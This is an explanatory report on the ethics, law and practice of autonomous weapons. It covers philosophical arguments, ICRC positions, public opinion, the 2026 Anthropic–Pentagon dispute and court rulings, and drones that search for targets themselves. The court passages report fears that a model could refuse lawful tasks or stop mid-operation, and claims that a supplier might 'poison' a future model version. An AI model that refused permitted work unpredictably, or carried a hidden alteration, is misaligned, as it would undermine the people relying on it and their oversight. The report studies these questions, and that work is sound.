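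The gap in responsibility may be wider in practice. Heyns points out that when responsibility is spread over many people, in effect nobody is responsible, and he expects armies might respond to a wrongful killing with a software update instead of a trial. Some philosophers would solve this by having a senior officer accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do. The relatives would then know who was responsible, but they still wouldn't get the reasons that Sparrow thinks they are owed.

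No weapon now in use can hold grudges or make calculations about prisoners, as the aircraft in Sparrow's example does. Sparrow said that the autonomous weapons of 2007 raised no new problem of blame. But he expected that human approval would only delay the problem, because battles would become too fast for people, enemies would attack the radio links, and once one country could fight without human oversight, every other country would have a strong incentive to follow. Ukraine's use of terminal guidance against jamming bears out his prediction about radio links. These are predictions about structural risk, however, and they could come true even if a commander answered for every death.

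### Death by sorting

Defenders of the dignity argument say that a machine wrongs a soldier by killing him, even if it has made no mistake and he is a lawful target, as soldiers on the battlefield usually are.

*On banning autonomous weapon systems* (Asaro, 2012) gives the fullest version of this argument. Asaro, a philosopher of technology at The New School, co-founded a committee of scholars that campaigns for robot arms control. He starts from the premise that killing a person is legitimate only if a responsible human being has considered whether that killing is justified. He argues that a machine applies rules to sensor data and cannot consider this question in the required sense. A general can delegate the authority to kill to a captain, who is also a responsible person, but nobody can delegate it to a machine, which bears no responsibility. Asaro concludes that people have a duty not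 to let a machine start a lethal attack by itself, even if it makes fewer mistakes than soldiers do.

He supports this with a comparison to courts. Applying the law of war takes interpretation, as a trial does, and due process includes the right to question whether a rule fits the case. Heyns uses the same comparison, and believes people would refuse to let a computer sentence anyone even if lawyers could not tell its rulings from a judge's. He also compares autonomous weapons to a mandatory death penalty, because in both cases someone decides in advance, and in the abstract, that a certain kind of person will die.

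Human Rights Watch puts more weight on what happens to the victim. Its researcher on the subject, Bonnie Docherty, argues that algorithms would turn human lives into numbers and so reduce soldiers and civilians alike to objects (quoted by Symons in *Banning killer robots*). *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023) adds that this kind of killing dehumanises the people who carry it out, because routine and official approval wear away their moral restraint.

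Campaigners have a tactical reason to prefer this argument. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* warns that a campaign built on harm to civilians implies that killing soldiers by machine is acceptable so long as civilians stay safe. Such a campaign would also be weakened if engineers built weapons that could tell soldiers from civilians.

The obvious objection is that shells and mines do not deliberate either. *Robots and Respect* (2016), a reply to a later paper by Sparrow, argues that killing with autonomous weapons is no more disrespectful than killing with accepted ones. An artillery crew twenty kilometres away knows nothing about the people its shells hit, and if death by shell does not insult a soldier's dignity, it is hard to see why death by autonomous drone would.

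The shell is a better example than the mine. Sparrow condemns both anti-personnel mines and autonomous weapons because nobody decides who dies, and most states have banned the mines. Asaro could answer that a human decided to fire the shell at that place and moment, and that this counts as considering the attack. But then the duty only requires someone to think about each attack, rather than each victim, and the argument depends on how much one decision may cover.

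Heyns accepts something close to this. He wants a human to deliberate somewhere in the process, though not necessarily about every release of force. He treats a commander's decision to send a weapon into an area with no civilians as a form of human control. He says much the same about a weapon that uses face recognition to find one particular person, provided not too much time passes between launch and attack, because a human picked the victim. So his version might permit an assassin's drone while forbidding one that searches a battlefield for anybody in enemy uniform. That position is coherent, since somebody did think about the assassin's target, but it shows that dignity offers little protection by itself.

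The argument is hardest to defend when a machine would save lives. Heyns predicts that this question will haunt the debate, but he would still refuse full autonomy. Asaro offers a more practical answer. If software can tell civilians from fighters better than any soldier, he says, the army should use it to advise soldiers, gaining the accuracy without giving up the decision. This works when there is a radio link and time to use it. If an enemy has jammed the link, an army may have to choose between a less accurate weapon, an autonomous one and no attack. A villager near the target has good reason to care more about accuracy than about who made the decision. Defenders of dignity must hold either that the targeted soldier's claim to human consideration comes before the villager's safety, or that the army should call off the attack.

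### Not knowing whom, when or where

The ICRC (2019) relied less on moral philosophy in a paper for the UN talks. It wrote that the consequences of autonomous weapons are unpredictable because the user cannot be sure which specific target the weapon will attack, or when and where. This uncertainty grows as the surroundings become more complex and as the weapon has more space and time to act.

The ICRC wants whoever activates a weapon to be satisfied beforehand that every strike will be lawful. Users who do not choose the target can judge this only if they have some other way to foresee the result.

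The ICRC considers two kinds of weapon unacceptable under any conditions. One is a weapon whose users cannot understand, predict or explain how it works. In its October 2025 position paper, the ICRC compares using such a weapon to firing blind and adds that machine learning makes the problem worse if the weapon's behaviour can change after launch. It expects complex swarms to have the same fault, because their members may behave together in ways that nobody designed. The ICRC (2026) repeated in March that such weapons may be indiscriminate by nature, which would make them unlawful everywhere.

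The other is the weapon that targets people. A lorry-mounted rocket launcher remains a military object from one hour to the next, but a person can gain or lose protection within seconds. A sensor may not distinguish a soldier bending to lay down a rifle from one about to raise it. According to the position paper, Canada and the United States treat a white flag as a request to talk, while France and Belgium treat it as surrender. A civilian who steals weapons from a base may be attacked if they are helping the enemy, but not if they are just a thief. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine a realistic battle in which autonomous weapons could target people without a serious risk of breaking the law. An army that sent them out in swarms unable to recognise surrender might also violate the ban on fighting so that there are no survivors.

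Military lawyers can reply that limits on area, duration and type of target restore the foresight that the user has lost. In the example of the launcher in the farmland, an officer who releases a drone for two hours over twenty kilometres cannot know whether the lorry will be in the village when the drone finds it, but one who releases it for ten minutes over fields that soldiers have just searched knows nearly as much as a gunner does. Bomber crews do not know exactly who is inside a building either, and the law requires only reasonable foresight from them.

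Since 2021 the ICRC has proposed limiting autonomous attacks on objects to targets that are military by nature, such as radars and warships, and to places without civilians. Armies already work in roughly this way. According to the ICRC's position paper, most current systems attack missiles, radars or ships, and a person supervises almost all of them. The unpredictability argument therefore shows that the danger of autonomous weapons rises with the freedom armies give them, not that they are dangerous in every setting, a conclusion that people who blame how the weapons are used can readily accept.

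The reply is much weaker for attacks on people. Shrinking the area does not help a drone to recognise that a wounded man is trying to surrender. An army could shorten the flight to a few seconds, but then an operator might as well choose the target. It could also program the drone to spare anyone who might be surrendering, if engineers can build software that reliably recognises such people. This part of the ICRC's case therefore rests on a factual premise that better sensors could in theory make false, though any fault in recognising surrender would be discovered only after the drone had killed people.

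### Evil in itself

In 2013 Wendell Wallach, an ethicist at Yale University, proposed classing machines that start lethal attacks as *mala in se*, evil in themselves. Writers on just war use the term for methods that no military advantage can excuse, and their usual examples are rape and biological weapons. Wallach wanted the classification to end the argument over how well these machines perform. He argued that they lack discrimination, empathy and the judgement to weigh civilian deaths against a military aim, that nobody can fully predict or control them, and that it is difficult or impossible to say who is responsible for what they do.

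Most of these reasons come from the other arguments and share their weaknesses. If limits on time and place make a weapon predictable, and its commander answers for it, two of Wallach's reasons no longer apply. Something evil in itself should not become acceptable through such changes. Empathy is the exception, because machines may never have it, but rifles don't have it either. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* goes further and argues that autonomous weapons are not morally problematic in principle. The label "evil in itself" also fits some weapons badly. Few people would apply it to a ship's gun that shoots down missiles, though that gun is autonomous.

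Wallach's proposal makes more sense as a rule than as a factual claim about machines. Governments that rule out poison gas entirely do not reconsider whenever a chemist makes a more precise gas. If autonomous attacks on people are likely to go wrong, and each army is likely to think that its own are the exception, a flat taboo may protect people better than deciding case by case. However, this argument is about how governments behave, and it needs evidence that their case-by-case decisions would usually be wrong.

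### Humanity and the public conscience

Moral revulsion might carry legal weight through a clause that the Russian delegate Friedrich Martens proposed at The Hague in 1899, when states could not agree on all the laws of war. Under the clause, people in cases that no treaty covers remain protected by custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". The clause is now in the Geneva Conventions and Additional Protocol I, and Heyns calls it a longstanding and binding rule.

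Critics of autonomous weapons use both halves of the Martens Clause, which refers to the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. They argue that a machine cannot act with humanity and that the public finds it abhorrent for a machine to decide to kill, so the weapons are unlawful even without a new treaty. Lawyers disagree about whether the clause supports this argument. On a narrow reading, it only restates that customary law continues to apply where no treaty covers the matter. Others read it as making humanity and public conscience sources of law in themselves, which would require someone to determine what the public conscience dictates.

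The best recent evidence comes from *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), published in May. It reports an online Ipsos survey of 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, conducted between late January and early March in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). Three uses were lethal and three were not, and within each group the machine's role grew from analysis to independent action. The most extreme use was a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention.

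That system came last in every country, but its average score fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in the United Kingdom (3.89). The table gives the average of the national scores for the eight countries other than China.

| | AI analyses data or identifies targets | AI suggests options to people | AI acts by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-lethal use | 5.2 | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| Lethal use | 5.0 | 4.9 | 4.4 |

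Lethality and automation lower support by almost the same amount. Lethal uses score 0.36 points below non-lethal ones on average, and fully automated uses score 0.38 points below those in which AI only analyses data or identifies targets. Combining the two has a larger effect than either alone, since full automation lowers support by about 0.2 points when the drones jam enemy radios and by nearly 0.6 when the system kills. These comparisons are rough because the six uses also differ in other ways, and one of them, suggesting evacuation routes to save soldiers, is easy to support.

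Respondents opposed lethal decisions by machines far more strongly in principle than in the example of the autonomous defence system. In those eight countries, average agreement that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control ranged from 5.7 to 6.2 out of 7, so many of the people who agreed must also have given the system a passing score. Jungherr and colleagues found that agreement with this principle was almost unrelated to support for the six uses taken together. It did predict lower support for the autonomous lethal system, but a belief that AI benefits society predicted higher support about four times as strongly. People who worried more about the risks of AI were slightly more favourable to military AI, possibly because they did not want rivals to have it alone.

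This is weak support for a ban under the Martens clause. The public singles out autonomous killing, as the critics say, but in eight of the nine countries respondents do not reject it on average. The wording may have made them more accepting, since "defence system" and "enemy units" suggest tanks at the border more than a drone following a man down a street. Jungherr and colleagues expect an offensive weapon would have met more opposition from people with principled objections. The survey also left out Ukraine, Russia and Israel, where respondents would have known much more about the subject.

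The views of religious leaders are another measure of conscience. Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), to protecting the human person in the age of AI. On 30 October 2026 he told a group of AI scientists that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight, Catholic World News reported in *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*. He also warned that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility, which fits Sparrow's view that the machine should not be put on trial. But "oversight" is a looser requirement than Asaro's. Taken literally, it might allow a weapon that attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Asaro would also require that person to judge each attack.

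### From weapons to advice and surveillance

Most of these arguments concern weapons that fire unaided, but armies choose many of their targets with software that only advises. Sparrow's argument is the easiest to apply to such software. He describes a fighter pilot whose computer turns radar signals into icons marked friend or foe, and he asks whether the pilot is still responsible if an icon is wrong. The officer who approves a strike on the lorry from a ranked list is in much the same position, and the answer is much the same for both. An officer who could have checked and did not is to blame for that. If the officer had neither the time nor the means to check, the blame moves to whoever set up the procedure. Someone is still to blame in that case, because people designed the procedure and can explain their choices.

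The two versions of the dignity argument differ over decision-support systems. Asaro's version allows them, provided that a person makes an informed decision before anyone dies. Experiments can test whether officers do so. If they don't, his objection applies in full, because the machine has in effect decided. Docherty's version applies even when an officer makes the decision, because software that scores suspects has turned them into numbers long before the officer sees the list, and the officer's signature does not undo that. But intelligence services kept card indexes of suspects before they had computers. If sorting people is itself the wrong, those indexes wronged people too, and the objection is no longer specific to machines.

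The ICRC's position paper on autonomous weapons leaves out decision-support systems, and most of its argument about unpredictability does not apply to them, because the officer who approves a strike knows the target, the time and the place. The rule that nobody may delegate the legal judgement to a machine process still applies. An officer who approves whatever the software proposes has broken that rule, even without launching an autonomous weapon. Wallach's category does not cover this case, since it applies to machines that start an attack.

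Surveillance platforms don't kill people, so arguments about lethal decisions hardly apply to them directly. Asaro suggests that similar reasoning might apply when machines decide on arrest, search, tracking or deportation, and the Pope's mention of freedom suggests the same. Both are concerned with who decides. If a face match sends a police officer to take a closer look, a person still decides what happens next, but if the match by itself closes a border gate, nobody does. This reasoning would rule out some automated policing but not all of it. It also wouldn't protect privacy, because a government could fully meet the demand for human judgement by employing enough officials to read every private message.

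## The case that the danger depends on reliability and safeguards

Some people hold that certain military uses of AI are unacceptable until the systems are reliable and proper oversight exists. They can accept that machines may one day select targets lawfully, but they would not allow it now. They attribute the danger to the technology's present faults, which engineers might fix, and doubt that law and command can make up for those faults in the meantime.

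A dispute in 2026 tested the view in practice. It was between Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, and the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 for work such as intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations.

### Two refusals

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department negotiated with Anthropic in autumn 2025 to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its platform for AI tools. It told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

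Both limits had always been in the usage policy for the department's work, and the department had given the company a top-secret clearance and an agreement worth up to $200 million with those limits in place. The department hardened its policy on 9 January 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

Anthropic's chief executive publicly explained the refusal on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that the most advanced AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons, and that such weapons need oversight and guardrails that don't yet exist. He did not object to them in principle. He called the partially autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital to the defence of democracy and thought fully autonomous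 ones might prove critical too. He had offered to work with the department to make the systems more reliable, but it had not accepted.

Amodei's argument about surveillance is different because it rests partly on principle. He called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values. He also argued that the law has not kept up with AI. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a picture of anyone's life. Better engineering would not help, since a more reliable model would be better at spying. The law has to change instead, and in a 28 February interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), Amodei argued that Congress should set the limits.

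The reliability argument is plausible for language models because they can give answers their makers did not intend, and the risk grows when they act with little supervision. The argument is much weaker for a warship's gun that fires only at incoming missiles, because engineers can test such a narrow task thoroughly.

Amodei's statement also doesn't specify an acceptable error rate, a test or who would judge the result. If a drone chose the right target 99% of the time and an army launched 20,000 of them a month, about 200 a month would attack the wrong target. Whether that is acceptable depends on the software, but also on how often soldiers make the same mistake and who lives nearby. Without an agreed test, a company that says "not yet" could keep refusing however reliable the software became, or drop its objection as soon as it needed the contract.

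### Who should set the limits

The department's best argument is that limits on the armed forces should come from the elected president and Congress, through law, and not from Anthropic's unelected executives. If every supplier could add its own conditions, the rules for American soldiers would vary with the products they used, and a company with worse values could impose worse conditions. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, made the point more calmly for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objected to a supplier of critical AI keeping control over lawful military uses.

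Officials also argued that the two limits were unnecessary. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that work without human involvement, according to the radio station WFMD.

Their other concern was dependability in combat. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, told the California court that Anthropic had proposed handling exceptions by requiring the department to call the company in real time. An officer facing incoming missiles can't wait for someone to answer the phone. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) notes that media reports in the court record identified the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan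 leader Nicolás Maduro in January. Before the department acted against Anthropic, Amodei had told it that the company had no objection to that use.

Anthropic conceded much of this. Amodei wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he offered to help it move to another supplier. A company that won't sell its product for two purposes has not vetoed an operation, because the department can buy elsewhere. Parnell's assurance also weakens the department's case, because the department gives up little by promising not to do something it never intends to do, unless it wants to keep the freedom to change its mind. And if Amodei is right about purchased data, some mass surveillance is lawful, so "all lawful uses" would include it.

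The point about authority still stands. Amodei himself wanted Congress to set the limits, so by his own account a contract clause is a temporary measure.

The two sides disagreed less about reliability than it seemed, because the due diligence that American officials expect of commanders also depends partly on how well a weapon is likely to perform. They disagreed over whether that judgement belongs to the manufacturer, who knows how the model fails, or the commander, who knows the battlefield. But an officer would find it hard to show due diligence after using a model that its supplier had warned in writing wasn't ready.

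### The designation and the lawsuits

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it did not, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage or subvert military systems. He also warned that he might use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential to it.

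Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Hegseth then designated it under two laws, and on 9 March Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
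| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Early order | 26 March: the judge blocked the designation | 8 April: the judges left it in force |
| Ruling | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by two votes to one |

The March injunction, by Judge Rita Lin, also blocked the orders that Trump and Hegseth had announced online, but it left the department free to change suppliers by lawful means. In April the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit (2026) refused to suspend the other designation during the case. The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, mainly financial, but gave more weight to the harm of forcing the military to keep an "unwanted vendor" during an active war. They did not yet decide whether the designation was legal. The department could therefore keep removing Claude from its systems despite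 the California injunction.

Lin's August ruling found little support for the department's reasons, which came from a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote one business day after Hegseth's announcement. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot see the department's prompts and cannot change or shut down a model once the department has deployed it. Government lawyers then argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. Michael's email to Amodei on 4 March, the day after the designation, also counted against him. It said the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had denied the company a fair hearing.

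The appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result a month later, under the broader law. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that section 4713 covers the risk that any person may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that its motive makes no difference. Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, that the majority had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions". The majority also disagreed with Lin about why the government made this designation, attributing it to the contract dispute rather than to Anthropic's public statements.

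Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" appears beside words such as "sabotage" and should therefore cover only subversive or deceptive acts. National Law Review warns that the majority's reading would let the government designate a software company merely because it can cut off customers who don't pay.

The courts also focused on different parts of the product. Lin described the two limits as purely contractual, since Anthropic had no way to enforce them through the software. The majority in Washington relied on the company's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude. Both descriptions can be accurate, because Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some requests and has customers sign a usage policy. The dangers differ, however, because soldiers can break a contract in an emergency, while a trained refusal might stop a task halfway through. Military Times' *US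 appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of models shutting down unexpectedly and causing operations to fail.

At the May hearing, Katsas worried that "the model is still unpredictable", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. He treated this as a reason to distrust the supplier, whereas Amodei had used much the same premise to argue for keeping Claude out of autonomous weapons. A model that might refuse a lawful order without warning might also attack something it shouldn't, so anyone who accepts Katsas's premise has some reason to accept Amodei's conclusion about weapons.

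None of the judges settled whether autonomous weapons are too unreliable to use. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor (summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). On 18 November, the administration urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November.

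By then the department had stopped using Anthropic's products, according to a BBC report in early October, and Claude was gone from the Maven Smart System. On 20 November Michael told CNBC that the department did not use Claude for "war activities". He also said in the interview, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), that Anthropic's terms forbade battlefield management and weapons development. His account of the terms doesn't match the court record, in which only two limits remained in dispute, and RedState reports that the company had allowed weapons development.

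### Where Anthropic drew the line

In June 2026 Bloomberg asked Amodei about Claude's reported role in American targeting systems. He said Anthropic did not know whether the military had used Claude in connection with the strike on the school in Minab, but that such use would not have crossed the company's limits.

The answer follows from his February definition of fully autonomous weapons as those that take people "out of the loop entirely" and automate both the selection of targets and the attack. Software that proposes a target to an officer does neither by itself. In the farmland example, Claude could help find the rocket launcher, work out its position, rank it against other targets and draft the case for a strike, as long as a person approved the attack. Anthropic's limit therefore depends on whether a person makes that decision, regardless of how carefully they check or who dies.

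This fits poorly with the reason Amodei gave for it. If a model is too unreliable to choose a target, its recommendations are unreliable too, and a bad recommendation can also kill children. To accept one use and refuse the other, Anthropic has to assume that the approving officer will catch most of the model's mistakes. An officer with an hour and independent photographs may do so, but it is doubtful that one with twenty seconds and a long list would. Anthropic could fairly reply that a contract needs a rule both sides can recognise, and that it is easier to check whether a person made the decision than whether they made it carefully. But a clear rule may not separate safe uses from dangerous ones. The company would also struggle to enforce either rule, since it can't see how the department uses Claude.

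The limit looks too strict in places without civilians, such as Schmitt's empty desert, but Amodei made no exception for such places. He could defend this by pointing out that a faulty weapon also endangers the soldiers who launch it, or that a supplier who can't see the battlefield can't confine a weapon to the desert.

Whether "not yet" is a separate position depends on what its supporters would say once a machine passed every reasonable test. Asaro and Heyns would still refuse to let it choose whom to kill. Amodei would apparently allow it, at least with proper oversight, so on weapons he would eventually agree with those who think the danger lies in how the technology is used. Until then, he wants a system shown to be reliable before anyone deploys it, while they would let a commander use one of doubtful reliability within tight limits. On domestic surveillance he is closer to those who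 object in principle, because no improvement in the software would satisfy him.

### OpenAI's agreement

The department still had language models after Anthropic's refusal. Hegseth's order kept Claude available for up to six months, and the military went on using it in the Iran war, as Freedom Bunker notes. The department had already contracted Google, OpenAI and xAI to supply models for GenAI.mil, and OpenAI announced a further agreement on the night of 27 February. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that OpenAI also opposed domestic mass surveillance and wanted people to remain responsible for the use of force, and that the agreement reflected both principles.

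OpenAI's terms were looser than those Anthropic had asked for. By OpenAI's account, the Pentagon may use its models for all lawful purposes, but the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI says this ties the Pentagon to the rules as they stood at the time, so a later change would not weaken the limit. However, the limit is only as strict as those rules, and the Pentagon's directive already permits some autonomous weapons after senior officials review them. Anthropic wanted to rule out a use that the government's rules might allow.

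OpenAI also promised technical safeguards. In an internal memo that *The Information* published, Amodei dismissed the deal's "safety layer" as "safety theater", though he was writing about a rival that had just taken his customer. Technical safeguards can be stronger than a contract because they work even when nobody reports a breach, but they are harder to reconcile with the September ruling. If training a model to refuse tasks counts as manipulating it, OpenAI's safeguards could expose it to the same designation. The department's consent protects OpenAI for now, but the department could withdraw it.

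### Institutions and incentives

The department's choice of other suppliers supports the structural position, which locates the danger in the institutions that buy, sell and approve these systems, and in their incentives, rather than in bad users or bad machines. The dispute seems to meet Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test for a structural risk, because Anthropic held out despite serious consequences for itself and the department still had language models from other companies. Hegseth had told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, none of which had raised such concerns. Google's departure from Project Maven in 2018 had a similar result.

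Refusal put the question before the public and two courts, and OpenAI felt the need to announce limits of its own. But suppliers now have a stronger reason to avoid a dispute. Anthropic estimated that the full set of government measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars, a loss that a smaller company might not survive.

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute criticises the safety standards applied to AI. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), she and Sarah Myers West argue that societies settled over decades how much risk to accept from nuclear plants and other safety-critical systems, and that engineers test such systems against those limits. AI has no agreed equivalent, and they argue that AI companies and some safety organisations have instead promoted their own looser standards, which they justify by the need to stay ahead of rivals. On this account,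 Amodei's warning about reliability may be correct, but a company that sells the model should not decide when it is ready.

Khlaaf and Hegseth agree that a vendor should not set the limits. Hegseth wants the elected government to be free to use whatever is lawful, while Khlaaf wants democratic debate to produce safety limits that would bind the government as well as its suppliers. An army that wants a weapon quickly is also poorly placed to judge whether that weapon is safe enough.

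Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* that autonomous weapons can replace soldiers in many roles, so a country attacking another loses fewer of its own people. Starting a war then does less political damage to its leaders. Between equally strong countries, this makes small clashes more likely, and any of them could escalate. When a strong country attacks a weak one, it faces less protest at home. The argument would hold even without mistakes or war crimes, and greater reliability could strengthen it by making war look cleaner.

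The main difficulty with this argument is that older technology, such as aircraft and long-range missiles, also lets countries attack with fewer losses. Nobody thinks armies should give up body armour to make their leaders hesitate to go to war. Autonomous weapons can also help the weaker side, as interceptor drones have helped Ukraine, and a country that can defend itself cheaply may deter an attack. It is hard to establish whether AI makes war more frequent overall, because every war has many causes.

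There is good reason to treat the structural argument of Simmons-Edler and colleagues as a separate view, although both people who blame use and people who blame the technology could claim it. Those who blame use can rightly point out that somebody always makes the choice, whether a president who starts a low-risk war or an official who writes a contract. But the remedies they usually propose, training and a disciplined chain of command, do nothing to restrain the president at the top of that chain. Those who blame the technology can point out that the harm arises even when everyone uses the weapon as intended and obeys the rules for its use. Yet the same drone is less dangerous in a country whose leader needs a vote in parliament before attacking than in one whose leader can act alone.

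Khlaaf's position overlaps more with this one. She objects partly to software errors and to officers who accept them without checking, which are hazards of normal use. These objections would largely disappear, as would Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons, if an independent body set strict limits and the systems met them. The argument about cheap wars would remain, and addressing it would require limits on when governments may fight and agreements between rivals.

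## Can autonomous drones tell military targets from civilians?

Most drones that journalists call AI-guided follow a target that a person has picked, but a few search for targets themselves. Whether software is reliable enough to choose targets depends on the task. There are public figures on how often drones hit targets that people picked, but hardly any on how often drones pick the wrong target when they search on their own.

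### Following a target and finding one

Target lock exists because drones often lose contact with their pilots just before they strike. Russian jamming is one cause, and the way a drone flies can be another. The Hornet strike drone connects to its operator through a Starlink satellite terminal, and a steep dive can break the connection, according to the Ukrainian news agency УНІАН's summary of reporting by Business Insider.

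Once the pilot marks a vehicle on the video feed, the software records how that patch of the picture looks, finds the same patch in the next frame and steers the drone towards it. It repeats this many times a second, even if the link to the pilot fails. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* lists target locking among the specific, predictable tasks that suit simple machine learning and small computers.

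A drone can follow a target without identifying it. Bondar (2026) explains in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* that the target lock on Russia's cheap Molniya drone follows a moving object that stands out from its background, but can't classify it as an armoured vehicle or anything else. The pilot therefore has to tell soldiers from civilians before the lock begins.

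Some risk remains after a drone locks onto a marked target. The lock can slip to another vehicle that crosses in front, and once the drone loses contact with its operator, nobody can call off the attack if a bus pulls up beside the target. Designers could remove that second danger by making the drone abort when it loses contact. The Latvian Blaze interceptor destroys itself in that case, УНІАН reports. But an army that bought target lock to keep attacking despite jamming would then lose most of the benefit.

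The crew of a drone that searches for its own targets loads a route, pictures of the terrain for navigation and a recognition model. The drone attacks whatever the model scores highly enough, so the score replaces a pilot's judgement about a particular vehicle.

### What armies have fielded

The first widely reported case of a drone that searches for its own targets being used in combat comes from Libya. A UN panel of experts wrote in 2021 that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had helped hunt down retreating fighters in 2020, and that they were programmed to be able to attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not establish whether software or a person had picked any particular target. Its report is good evidence that armies had drones able to attack without an operator in 2020, but much weaker evidence that anyone used them that way.

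Ukraine relies mostly on target lock. In 2024 its forces began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, a small fraction of the nearly 2 million the country built that year, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Use has grown quickly since then. Brave1, a defence technology organisation backed by the Ukrainian government, says that hits with AI guidance have risen tenfold since the start of 2026, the news agency РБК-Украина reports in *Дрон сам находит и уничтожает цель*. Some of the guidance comes as a separate module, such as the TFL-1, made by the company The Fourth Law. On the LITAVR, a Ukrainian drone, the operator controls only the speed in the last phase of flight.

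Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who is now an analyst for a Ukrainian drone regiment, told Business Insider that every system at the front largely keeps a human in the loop. The Bumblebee drone, from Eric Schmidt's company Swift Beat, can pick out a target from a database of targets and work with or without a pilot, according to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026). Ukraine has also tested drones that choose their own targets, using them against fuel depots and military equipment in occupied Crimea. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, said no civilians died in those tests.

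Bondar concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, which carries a warhead of up to three kilograms over 40 to 60 kilometres. The V2Us that Ukrainian forces intercepted in June and July 2025 contained mobile-network modems, so an operator could have played some part. Those from October and November had none, so there was no link to jam and no one could intervene. The missing modem doesn't prove that the drone picks its own targets, since it could be flying to preset coordinates. The recognition software is better evidence, because the V2U reportedly runs a version of YOLOv5, a freely available program for finding objects in pictures.

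By the summer of 2026 Russia was testing similar equipment on the Molniya, a foam and plywood drone whose first version cost about $300. Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s in September 2025. Those drones had target lock at most, but Russia already builds the airframe in such numbers that it could quickly put a new recognition model into wide use.

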